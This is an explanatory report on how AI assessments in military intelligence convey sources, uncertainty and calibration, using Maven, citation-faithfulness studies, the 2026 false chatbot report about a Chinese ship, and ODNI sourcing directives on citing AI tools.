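# Evidence, Uncertainty and Source Citation in AI Assessments for Military Decisions

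## What a commander needs to know about a machine's assessment

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence holdings, label objects in satellite and drone imagery, draft reports, and suggest targets or plans. This software includes computer-vision models, which are trained on images to find and name objects such as vehicles, and language models, which are trained on text to generate answers, summaries and reports. A chatbot is one way of using a language model. Both types of model are usually part of a decision-support system, software that informs a human military decision without carrying it out.

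An AI assessment is a statement about the world, for example that a truck at a certain grid reference is a missile launcher. An AI recommendation proposes an action, such as striking the launcher with a particular aircraft. A recommendation depends on the assessment behind it, so if the truck is actually a milk tanker, it hardly matters how well the software chose the aircraft.

Intelligence staffs had conventions for showing their evidence long before AI. In the United States, the main ones are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain how uncertain their main judgements are. The directive was written for analysts who know where each statement came from, but when software has done part of the work, there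 may be nobody who knows this.

### From the sensor to the screen

Public sources give a fairly good view of how Maven Smart System, the US Department of Defense's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, produces an assessment. Palantir is its main software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of this material comes from people who built or bought the system, so it is better evidence of how Maven is meant to work than of how often it is right.

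Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and the truck later appears on a commander's screen as a probable missile launcher.

The first record is the video, with its time, position and camera angle. There may also be an intercepted radio message and a two-week-old report from an informant. People close to the collection know the weaknesses of each best. ODNI lists factors a reader would want to know, including the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the chance of deliberate deception. A short statement of such factors is called a source descriptor. If nobody writes one at this point, later users may be unable to reconstruct it.

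Maven's installation at US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and industry sources told CSIS that the figure has since grown significantly. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. A single map saves them a great deal of labour, but it removes a rough clue to where information came from, because analysts knew which terminal had produced each printout. Unless the software keeps the origin and date attached to each item, analysts can mistake an old report for a current one, or treat two entries from the same informant as independent confirmation.

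Next, a computer-vision model processes the video. Such a model typically computes a score for each label it has learned, and the software marks an object when the top score passes a threshold. In Maven the mark is a yellow box. If the display shows only the box and its label, the user cannot see that "fuel truck" scored almost as high as "launcher", or that the model scored the same vehicle below the threshold ten minutes earlier.

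A model's scores may leave out some of the uncertainty. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) separates two kinds of uncertainty in military image recognition. An image may resemble the training images but lack the features needed to identify the object, as when branches hide half of a truck (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the image may be unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). In the paper's admittedly simplified example, a model has learned to tell vehicle types apart by camouflage pattern, although the enemy paints the same patterns on several types. An analyst who can see that the model relied on camouflage will discount the label. If the enemy then introduces a new pattern, an explanation of the label could mislead the analyst, who needs a warning that the training data included nothing similar.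 According to the paper, standard deep-learning methods in 2020 supplied neither the explanation nor the warning. Tomsett and colleagues expected unfamiliar images to be common in operations, because surroundings and adversaries change faster than anyone can collect and label new data.

Human analysts review and validate Maven's labels, a process that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. If the system stores only the approval, a later reader can't tell whether the analyst checked a labeled truck against last week's imagery or just glanced at the label and agreed.

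A language model may be used at this stage. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from vision models and identify patterns across time. Commonly, software first retrieves records that seem relevant to a user's question, and the model generates an answer from them. If the search misses a report, the answer will not reflect it. The model may also receive a passage from a longer document without the paragraph that qualified it.

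When a model writes an assessment, it can present what a sensor recorded, what somebody assumed and what the model itself inferred in the same tone, without distinguishing them. ODNI requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements. The model may also produce a fabrication (usually called a hallucination), which is fluent text that no source supports. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes references with plausible authors, venues and identifiers that do not exist. Connecting the model to a database does not fully solve this problem, because the model can still corrupt the details while it processes the search results.

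A person or a program then puts the text into a standard format, and readers tend to assume that the usual work was done to produce it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, relaying CNN's anonymous sources, describes an analyst who used AI again to format a chatbot's false finding about a Chinese ship as a standard intelligence report.

By now the truck is an entry in a target database. Defense One (2026) sets out the American process as the journalist Shashank Joshi describes it. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets along with "no strike" lists. A weaponeer matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders to units. The intelligence directorate works out what the truck is, and the people who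 handle the entry afterwards have other jobs. If the directorate lists the truck as a launcher, the weaponeer will choose a munition for a launcher.

Maven brings several of these stages into one interface, including an algorithm that proposes and ranks the assets available for a strike. CSIS holds that this can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is a large gain in output, but it doesn't show how often the entries were wrong or whether the people in the cell could have found out.

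### Three separate questions

A commander looking at the truck can ask where the assessment came from, how likely it is to be true, and whether anyone can check it. Provenance is the record of where information came from and what people or software did to it on the way. Likelihood is the probability that the judgement is true. Checking usually depends on a citation, a reference that ties a particular claim to a source the reader can find. The reader also needs access to that source and time to read it.

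A machine's assessment may have a perfect record of its sources and still rest on an informant who lied. It may also cite a real document that does not support its claim, and this seems to be common. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from online expert communities to ten language models with web search, then compared the answers with the cited pages that could be retrieved. In 30.6% of the resulting 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its source, the sentence misrepresented the source or had no basis in it. In most of these cases the source did not support the sentence at all, but in some it contained the claim and the answer had dropped a critical qualifier or reversed the claim's direction.

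A separate problem, at 27.1%, was poor choice of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The two faults were largely unrelated, and models that represented their sources faithfully tended to pick worse ones. A language model did the grading, with human checks on samples, and the questions were civilian, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a classified system. But there is no obvious reason the fault itself would be limited to the public web.

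Software that checks only whether a reference exists would pass all of those citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim as different problems, and points to evidence that judging support is hard even for strong models. A second AI system's approval of a citation is therefore also uncertain evidence that the source supports the claim.

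*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can also be correct when its citations fail to support it. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), one small model gave a wrong answer with a correct citation in 6.2% of the test examples. A reader who opens the source in such a case has a fair chance of catching the error, which is the practical reason to include citations even when they are imperfect.

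A citation may also support a claim without being the source the system used to reach it. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the cited documents are the expected ones, and whether removing a document from the model's input changes the answer or its citations. If the system still identifies a truck as a launcher after someone removes the cited report from its input, the report may well support the claim, but it does not explain how the system arrived at it.

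A system may also give a confidence figure without a source. Suppose a detection system reports the truck with 80% confidence, and in past tests about 80 in every 100 such detections were correct. That record gives the commander some reason to trust the figure, but the commander cannot tell from it which image the system used or how old the image was, and the staff have no source to examine. The figure may be good enough for deciding where to send the next drone. It is a much weaker basis for a strike on this particular truck, because the staff cannot tell whether this detection is one of the 80 that are correct or one of the 20 that are wrong.

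Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. Because of this bias, a source the commander could check offers little protection if the output looks so convincing that everyone thinks checking is unnecessary.

### Likelihood, analytic confidence and confidence scores

Likelihood and analytic confidence are easily confused. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen or that a claim is true. Agencies express it in words or numbers, and on the American scale "likely" means 55 to 80%. Analytic confidence is how well supported that estimate is. According to ODNI, it may be based on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic.

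Analysts can judge two trucks to be equally likely, at 70%, to be launchers. For the first, they have fresh imagery and a long record of similar vehicles at similar sites, of which about 70% turned out to be launchers. For the second, they have one old report from an informant and a feeling that it is more probable than not. They would state high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second. One more drone pass could easily move the second estimate to 20% or 95%, so waiting for it is worth more than it would be for the first truck.

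ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts have also confused them. The 2007 version of ODNI's directive called for confidence levels without defining them, and the National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies then used the term inconsistently.

A confidence score is the number that an AI system attaches to its own output. It is a likelihood only if tests have shown that it matches how often the outputs are right. It is not analytic confidence, because nobody has weighed the sources to produce it. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer* describes a study in which language models gave a probability for each patient's outcome. The average prediction was between 78 and 83% of the rate at which the event occurred. The sample was small, and the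 paper does not claim that every version of the method was significantly off. It still does not treat the raw output as a validated probability, because the prompt never specified a time period. An estimate of a 70% chance of an attack has the same defect if it gives no time period.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its assessments prove true. If a system makes 100 assessments, each with a stated probability of 80%, and 60 prove true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A commander who relied on the stated probability would have planned for 20 wrong assessments, but 40 were wrong.

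The Brier score puts a single number on this kind of performance. For each assessment, take the gap between the forecast *f* (here 0.8) and the outcome *o* (1 if true, 0 if false), and square it. The score is the mean over all *N* assessments:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and lower is better. If the system states 80% each time, each of the 60 true assessments contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the 40 false ones contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.4 + 25.6 = 28, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.28. If the system had stated 60% each time, the contributions would have been 0.16 and 0.36, the total 9.6 + 14.4 = 24, and the score 0.24. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that American intelligence's research agency used Brier scores to pick the winner of forecasting tournaments between 2011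 and 2015.

*How to measure metacognition* breaks the score into outcome variance plus calibration error minus resolution. Outcome variance depends only on how often the event happens, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual rate, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Resolution is higher when a system gives different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. It is zero for a system that gives every case the same probability, so the total is 0.24 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.28.

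Moving every forecast to 60% removes the calibration error but does not improve resolution. *Metacognition about the past and future* makes the same point about people, who can be well calibrated on average by stating their usual success rate every time, without distinguishing one trial from another. A commander with 100 suspected launchers, all at 60%, has calibrated forecasts but cannot tell from them which launchers to look at first. Another system might put 60 of them at 90% and the other 40 at 15%. If 54 of the first group and 6 of the second are launchers, that system is equally well calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.105.

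Scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare because they depend partly on the base rate (how common the thing sought is among everything examined). *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, a study of researchers predicting whether their papers would be accepted, illustrates this. If 25% of papers get in and everyone predicts 25%, the score is 0.1875. That is better than the 0.24 above, but these forecasts are no more informative about any single paper than the 60% system's are about any single truck. If everyone predicts 80%, the score is 0.49. A supplier's Brier score therefore means little until the buyer knows the base rate in the test and how a constant forecast would have scored on the same cases.

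A good record in one place also does not guarantee one elsewhere. The changes in terrain, equipment and enemy behaviour that concern Tomsett and colleagues can make a system poorly calibrated while its scores look the same. For example, an 80% score that testers verified on desert imagery is untested for trucks under trees.

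## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the episode public on 18 September.

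### Who vouched for what

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces several paragraphs of CNN's account word for word. That account relies on unnamed sources, and some of its claims have more sources than others. Four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air. The two phrases used in most of the headlines, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from a single person.

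Other outlets lost some of these distinctions. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says all four sources described both the boarding party and the aircraft. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* and The Indian Express attribute the two phrases to two different people, so a second witness seems to confirm the first. All of these articles are based on CNN's report, so the number of them doesn't strengthen the evidence.

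The retellings also differ on how the chatbot got its material. Hindustan Times reported that it combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) held by the government. The Indian Express reported that the analyst gave the chatbot the intercepts. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because the software may have chosen the evidence in the first version, while a person chose it in the second.

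CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The second question may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, only that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". A refusal to comment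 as a matter of policy is weak evidence either way. The outline of the story seems credible because four people described the plans to intercept, but the account of how close the two countries came to fighting is one person's opinion.

### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, started with intelligence reporting about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. This was indirect evidence of what the ship carried, and the analyst may have had only someone else's summary of the manifest. The analyst then asked a chatbot about the reporting, and it identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.

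CNN reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, which could describe either of two mistakes. The chatbot may have drawn a bad inference from real evidence. For example, the manifest might list vacuum pumps, an intercept might mention a buyer in Iran, and a public website might explain that uranium enrichment plants use such pumps. A language model could combine these into one confident sentence about nuclear components, even if all three items were true and the pumps were on their way to a food factory. Alternatively, the chatbot may have fabricated the item of cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot "made up a conclusion", but the article was relaying CNN's report and had no independent evidence of which mistake occurred.

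A citation to the line in the manifest would expose the second mistake quickly, because a reader who opened the manifest would find that the item isn't there. It would help less with the pumps, because that line exists and the reader would need someone who knows what else such pumps are used for. The reader could still see that the manifest lists "pumps" and that the word "nuclear" was added later. The intelligence report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had citations or, if it did, whether they pointed to the manifest or to something vaguer.

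A likelihood would have helped in a different way. Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, and an unexpected identification by a chatbot, with no other evidence, should probably move an analyst from "very unlikely" to "worth checking". If the report had put the chance at 20%, the commander could have had the ship followed while staff looked for the original manifest. Boarding a Chinese vessel on a 20% chance would be hard to justify. But the analyst would have needed some basis for the 20%, and the chatbot's confidence score would not have provided it.

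The public evidence is slightly better on whether the report was marked as using AI. CNN reported that officials discovered the chatbot's role when they "dug deeper" into the report, so it either had no visible mark or had one that nobody had noticed. A mark reading "produced with AI assistance" might have prompted an earlier check, but it would have covered both of the analyst's uses of AI, which carried very different risks. Commanders would soon learn to ignore such a mark if most reports had it because software had tidied the layout. A more useful mark would show which part the software did, for example that a chatbot identified the cargo and nobody had checked its answer against the manifest.

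TechRadar notes that there is no information on what checks anyone made before the report reached the people preparing the operation, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. Some research suggests that analysts are badly placed to catch such errors. Defense One (2026) describes work at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". It is a reason to have the answer checked by someone who did not put the question to the chatbot. This second reader would need the manifest reporting, the intercepts and the chatbot's original answer. From the finished report alone, they could judge only whether the claim was plausible, and a shipment of nuclear components probably seemed plausible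 during a war with Iran.

### Why the second use of AI mattered

The analyst's second use of AI was to format the findings as a standard report. Of the two uses, this one looks harmless, and the Pentagon encourages it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the department launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, promising that staff could use it to "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse imagery. It is not known whether the analyst used that platform.

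A standard format mainly saves readers time, because they know where to find things. It also used to be a fair sign that somebody had done the work behind a report, because writing one took some effort and analysts had little reason to spend it on a finding they had not looked into. Once software can produce the same document in seconds, the format is a much weaker sign of that work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that analysts have 100 findings and have checked 50 of them. Writing up findings is tedious, so they write formal reports on 45 of the checked findings and only 5 of the unchecked ones. A reader who receives one of these reports can be 90% sure that an analyst checked the finding. Now suppose AI makes writing up almost effortless, and analysts report the same 45 checked findings and 40 unchecked ones. The reader can then be only 53% sure (45 out of 85). The reports look the same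 as before, so readers have no cue to trust them less, and those with long experience of the old reports may be the slowest to adjust.

The formatting step may also change the content. If the chatbot's first answer contained a hedge such as "could be consistent with", rewriting the answer in brisk official prose might remove the hedge, as models sometimes did with web pages in the tests by Seo and colleagues. Nobody has reported that this happened to the ship report.

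It is also uncertain how much the format influenced anyone in this case. Ynetnews describes the standard report as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's close Romanian rendering of CNN's article, includes a similar remark without a source, so it may be the reporters' own explanation. Given what the report alleged, commanders might have moved just as fast on an informal message. Still, the format is a plausible part of the explanation, since The Maritime Executive describes a report "formatted like any other" that commanders treated as accurate.

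Reports written largely by software are likely to become more common. In April 2026, around the time of the ship episode, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis spoke of the agency's first intelligence report written without human involvement. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), he expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Readers of such reports will be wrong to assume from the layout that a person has weighed the sources.

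### Calls for an inquiry, and claims of other errors

Two days after CNN's story, news outlets were reporting a letter from three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their main demand is that inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, get unrestricted access to examine the ship episode and a strike in Minab, Iran. The senators also want more public disclosure of the findings. Report's Russian-language *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) adds that they asked for the same access to any incidents not yet public.

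In their letter, the senators cite "a public report" and write of a "potential AI-hallucination", so the letter is not a second confirmation of the story. Gulf News points out that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. An inspector general with access to the chatbot's logs could settle most of the open questions, including which tool the analyst used, what it had access to and who approved the report for release.

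The senators also argue that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve this, since human analysts have never kept all their own errors out of their products. A more realistic requirement would be that readers can find an error before acting on it.

It is unclear how often such errors happen. One of CNN's sources said that the hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence community since these tools began to spread. The claim came without a number or a second example, and The Maritime Executive has since attributed it to CNN's "sources", in the plural. Language models readily produce unsupported statements, so the ship is probably not the only case, but one anonymous remark is not enough to estimate how many others there have been.

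Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute reports faster, and sources worried that younger analysts, who are used to AI tools, question them too little. Officials also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, with no common rules for verifying their output. The Daily Beast quotes Cohen describing consternation inside the Pentagon about the lack of overarching guidance from the defence secretary, whose January strategy aims to give AI tools to three million personnel.

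American analysts already had ODNI's directive, but there was no single standard across organisations. A commander who receives reports from several organisations therefore can't assume that "verified" means the same thing in each.

Comment outside the United States was similar. Feng (2026) interviewed Shen Yi of Fudan University for *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Shen warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. Feng, too, took the facts of the episode from CNN.

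### The human check that worked

The chatbot had no power to deploy anyone. Officials went back to the underlying information and found the mistake, and people stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with finding it, though the CNN paragraphs on Slashdot mention only "officials".

How reassuring this is depends on why they looked, which isn't clear from the press accounts. If every boarding gets this kind of review, the military has a safeguard that works, though uncomfortably late. If someone just happened to have doubts that day, the same error could get through next time. A boarding also leaves time to reconsider, because crews and aircraft have to get into position and a commander can call them back. A commander deciding whether to strike a moving vehicle may have only minutes.

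Analysts misjudged a Chinese cargo long before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. AI probably reduces the work between a suspicion and a finished report. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. An analyst who has to read the manifest, go through the intercepts and write the text has several chances to notice inconsistencies, far more than one who asks a single question and then requests a formatted report.

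## American rules for citing sources and AI tools in intelligence

If the analyst in the ship case had fully followed American sourcing rules, a reader could have traced the word "nuclear" back to a chatbot. Most of these rules are in three ODNI documents. *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203) covers how analysts reason and present their reasoning. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) covers citations. Standard 206-01, which ODNI revised on 2 December 2024, applies the citation rules to public and commercial information and includes ODNI's first rules for citing AI tools.

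### Evidence, assumptions and alternatives

ODNI sets nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203. Analysts must describe their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, analyse alternatives, address the reader's needs, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, judge accurately, and use visual material where it helps.

The standard on source quality covers an analyst's methods as well as sources. A language model that condenses fifty intercepts into one paragraph is part of the method, so there is a good case that analysts should have disclosed such tools even before ODNI wrote rules on AI.

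The standard on separating evidence from judgement defines an assumption as a supposition that an analyst uses to frame or support an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence, and they should explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong. In the earlier example of the vacuum pumps, the unstated assumption is that the pumps on the manifest are the ones the buyer in Iran was discussing.

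Analysing alternatives means systematically evaluating competing explanations. ODNI considers this particularly important when major judgements are very uncertain, or when an unlikely event would have serious results. Analysts should also name indicators, which are observations that would make one explanation more or less likely. A chatbot can list alternatives quickly, but the list is of little use until someone works out which evidence would distinguish between them.

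### What a citation must contain

Under Directive 206, an analyst adds a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source, or whenever a judgement, estimate, alternative view or confidence level depends on one. The endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst who learned about a ship's cargo from a chatbot's summary of the manifest should therefore cite the manifest.

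Each endnote gives the originator of the information, a unique identifier for the document, the title, the date and any page number. It also gives the classification of the note, the extracted information and the whole source document. ODNI allows analysts to leave out some of these details to protect secrets, as long as a reader with the right access can still find the source.

A source descriptor goes in the main text or, failing that, in the endnote. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the original report and must disclose and explain any substantial change. This rule matters more when software rewrites text, because a model may shorten "a second-hand source with no reporting record" to "a source", and the analyst who signs the report has to notice the change.

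A source summary statement describes the evidence as a whole. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, which of them matter most to the main judgements, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. This seems unfortunate, because a commander with little time will learn more from a good summary statement than from a long list of endnotes.

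ODNI asks analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists and does not let them add background references merely to show how widely they searched. The long lists of links that chatbots readily supply are therefore no substitute for proper citation.

### The fields for an AI tool

The 2017 version of Standard 206-01 was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence sourcing, reports that it did not mention AI. The 2024 version covers machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. According to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, an analyst should record the tool, its version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, its measured performance and, for generative AI, the prompt (the text the user typed in). Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post from a company that sells intelligence software,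 reproduces a sample descriptor that names an invented chatbot and quotes the whole prompt.

| Field | What the reader learns | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Which software produced the output | Whether the supplier changed it without changing the version number |
| Prompt | What the analyst asked | Hidden instructions, earlier conversation and any documents the software retrieved |
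| Parameters | Settings such as the score at which a vision model marks an object | What the model scored just below that setting |
| Training data | What kinds of cases the model learned from | Whether this case resembles them |
| Performance | How often the model was right in tests | How often it is right here |

The performance field needs particular care. Zubic's examples are precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose testers show a model 500 missile launchers and 500 other vehicles. It marks 450 of the launchers and, wrongly, 50 of the other vehicles, so its precision and recall are both 90%. If a unit then uses the model where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, at the same error rates it marks 9 launchers and 99 other vehicles. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to about 8%. An analyst who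 accurately cited the 90% precision could badly mislead a commander unless the citation also gave the base rate, the share of launchers among the test vehicles.

Standard 206-01 also deals with companies that resell data. According to Pangea Research, if a provider is not the original source, the citation should give the owner or creator of the data, where it is hosted, and any changes made to it. An analyst can only include these details if someone has found them out. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) separately requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to identify the original sources of the commercial data they use.

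### One sentence about a port

Here is an invented sentence of the kind a chatbot might write:

> Satellite imagery confirms that the freighter at Port Karsa is loading naval mines to close the strait.

An analyst who applied all three documents might write this instead:

> A commercial satellite image taken on 3 May shows 14 covered cylinders on the quay beside the freighter (note 1). On 19 April, a dock worker who had heard about the ship's next cargo from a colleague described it as "naval equipment" (note 2). We judge that the cylinders are likely to be naval mines (note 3). This assumes that the worker was describing the same cargo. If he was not, mines are unlikely, and gas tanks for the refinery beside the port are the main alternative. Trucks carrying the cylinders to the refinery would point to gas tanks. We have low confidence in the judgement because nobody has seen under the covers.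 The image is our most important source, and the worker's report adds only weak support. We have no information on what the ship will do next.
>
> Note 1. Unclassified. Company X, image 4471, "Port Karsa, east quay", 3 May 2026. Information and source both unclassified. Haze hides part of the quay.
>
> Note 2. Secret. Agency Y, report 0826, "Port Karsa cargo", 19 April 2026, page 2. Information and source both secret. The worker has second-hand access and no reporting record.
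>
> Note 3. Secret. Chatbot Z, version 2.1, default settings, 5 May 2026. Prompt: "What could the cylinders in these two reports be?" The supplier does not disclose the training data, and nobody has tested the tool on cargo. The chatbot suggested mines. An analyst read both reports and found that neither mentions them. Answer saved as file 118.

The revised version omits the word "confirms" and the unsourced claim about a plan to close the strait. The commander can now see that the identification rests on the worker's remark, and that a drone watching the refinery road might settle the question.

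The third note records a method but adds no evidence about the cylinders, because the chatbot had only the two reports that the analyst also had. If the analyst had thought mines unlikely before asking the chatbot, its suggestion would be a reason to reread the reports, but would not by itself justify raising the likelihood. A careless report might include only the third note, and its correctly formatted citation would then refer the reader only to the chatbot's guess.

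### What grade could a language model carry?

Armed forces also rate intelligence with a letter for the source followed by a number for the information, though Directive 206 does not require this. An A source is reliable, B usually reliable, C fairly reliable, D not usually reliable and E unreliable. For the information, 1 means other sources have confirmed it, 2 that it is probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable. F and 6 mean the rater cannot judge. A good informant who passes on a wild rumour might get B4, while a stranger whose story fits everything else the staff know might get F2.

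Raters are supposed to decide the letter and the number separately, but *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that US Army personnel mostly gave matching pairs, such as B2, in which the second grade adds little to the first. *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) found that army intelligence officers differed considerably in the probabilities they attached to the same grades. Both studies are about half a century old, and training may have improved since, but they give reason to doubt that a grade means the same thing to its writer and its reader.

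A reliability rating of F, which means "cannot be judged", is accurate for an untested language model. However, if every model received an F, readers might think of a model as an unknown informant who was at a port, for example, and may or may not be telling the truth about what happened there. A language model turns text into other text and has not witnessed the events it describes, so the relevant measure is how often it processes the text correctly.

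Pangea Research describes Standard 206-01 as treating AI tools as sources, with a tool's training data as its access and the tool's accuracy rate as its reliability. The comparison usefully reminds analysts that a tool has limits they should disclose. But when a chatbot answers from retrieved reports, its access to the events at a port depends mainly on who wrote those reports, not on its training data. Its reliability also varies with the task, so a single letter cannot express it. A model that copies ship names from manifests almost perfectly may be poor at working out what the cargo is for, and a new version may be better at one task and worse at the other.

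Reports would be clearer if they left the grade on the original source and gave the tool's error rate separately. Suppose that 80% of an informant's claims are true and a model reproduces 90% of them correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 72% of the model's sentences (0.8 × 0.9) will be both faithful to the informant and true. A reader who saw only the informant's B grade would miss the errors added by the model.

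The number rating is also easy to inflate, because staff may count a chatbot's output as confirmation of a report that the chatbot has already read. They should give a 1 only after tracing the supposed confirmation to a source that had its own access to the event.

### Where the rules run out

Directive 206 applies to "covered analytic products", the types of product that agencies nominate and ODNI lists centrally. These products must convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. The definition of an analytic product includes databases and graphics, so a map of suspected launchers could qualify. But an agency's analysts must have created the product, the agency must have reviewed or validated it, and it must go to readers outside the agency.

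This appears to leave out much of what a commander reads. Raw reports, such as an intercept or an informant's account, are normally material for assessments rather than assessments themselves. A summary that a command post writes for its own commander stays inside the command. It is also unclear who has to comply. The National Security Act, which defines the intelligence community, names the intelligence branches of the armed services but not combatant commands such as Special Operations Command, where the ship analyst worked. The president or senior officials can designate other organisations, and the Pentagon can impose similar rules of its own. The public accounts do not establish whether Directive 206 covered the ship report.

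A trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network that Standard 206-01 applies to open-source reporting and all-source analysis across the intelligence community. The two commercial guides differ on how much it requires. Babel Street describes a source descriptor as mandatory in every citation, while Pangea Research describes tiers. In Pangea's account, finished assessments need full descriptors, curated reports such as daily media summaries need simple identification of sources, and internal holdings need good metadata but no formal citations. The standard covers public and commercial information, so a vision model that examines secret drone video doesn't clearly fall under it.

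A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires agencies to tell recipients when an intelligence AI system has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from the system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable" and, where relevant, design their AI so that analysts can comply with Directives 203 and 206. But almost none of this applies to an unmodified AI tool that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms. An analyst who lawfully used a free public chatbot would therefore not have to tell recipients, although ODNI has probably vetted that tool less than any other.

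Readers usually can't reproduce a chatbot's answer from the cited prompt. Chatbots commonly choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The answer may also depend on hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and the documents the software retrieved, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time a reader tries to check. Babel Street's sample prompt asks for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*, but a reader can't tell from the prompt whether the chatbot supplied real ones.

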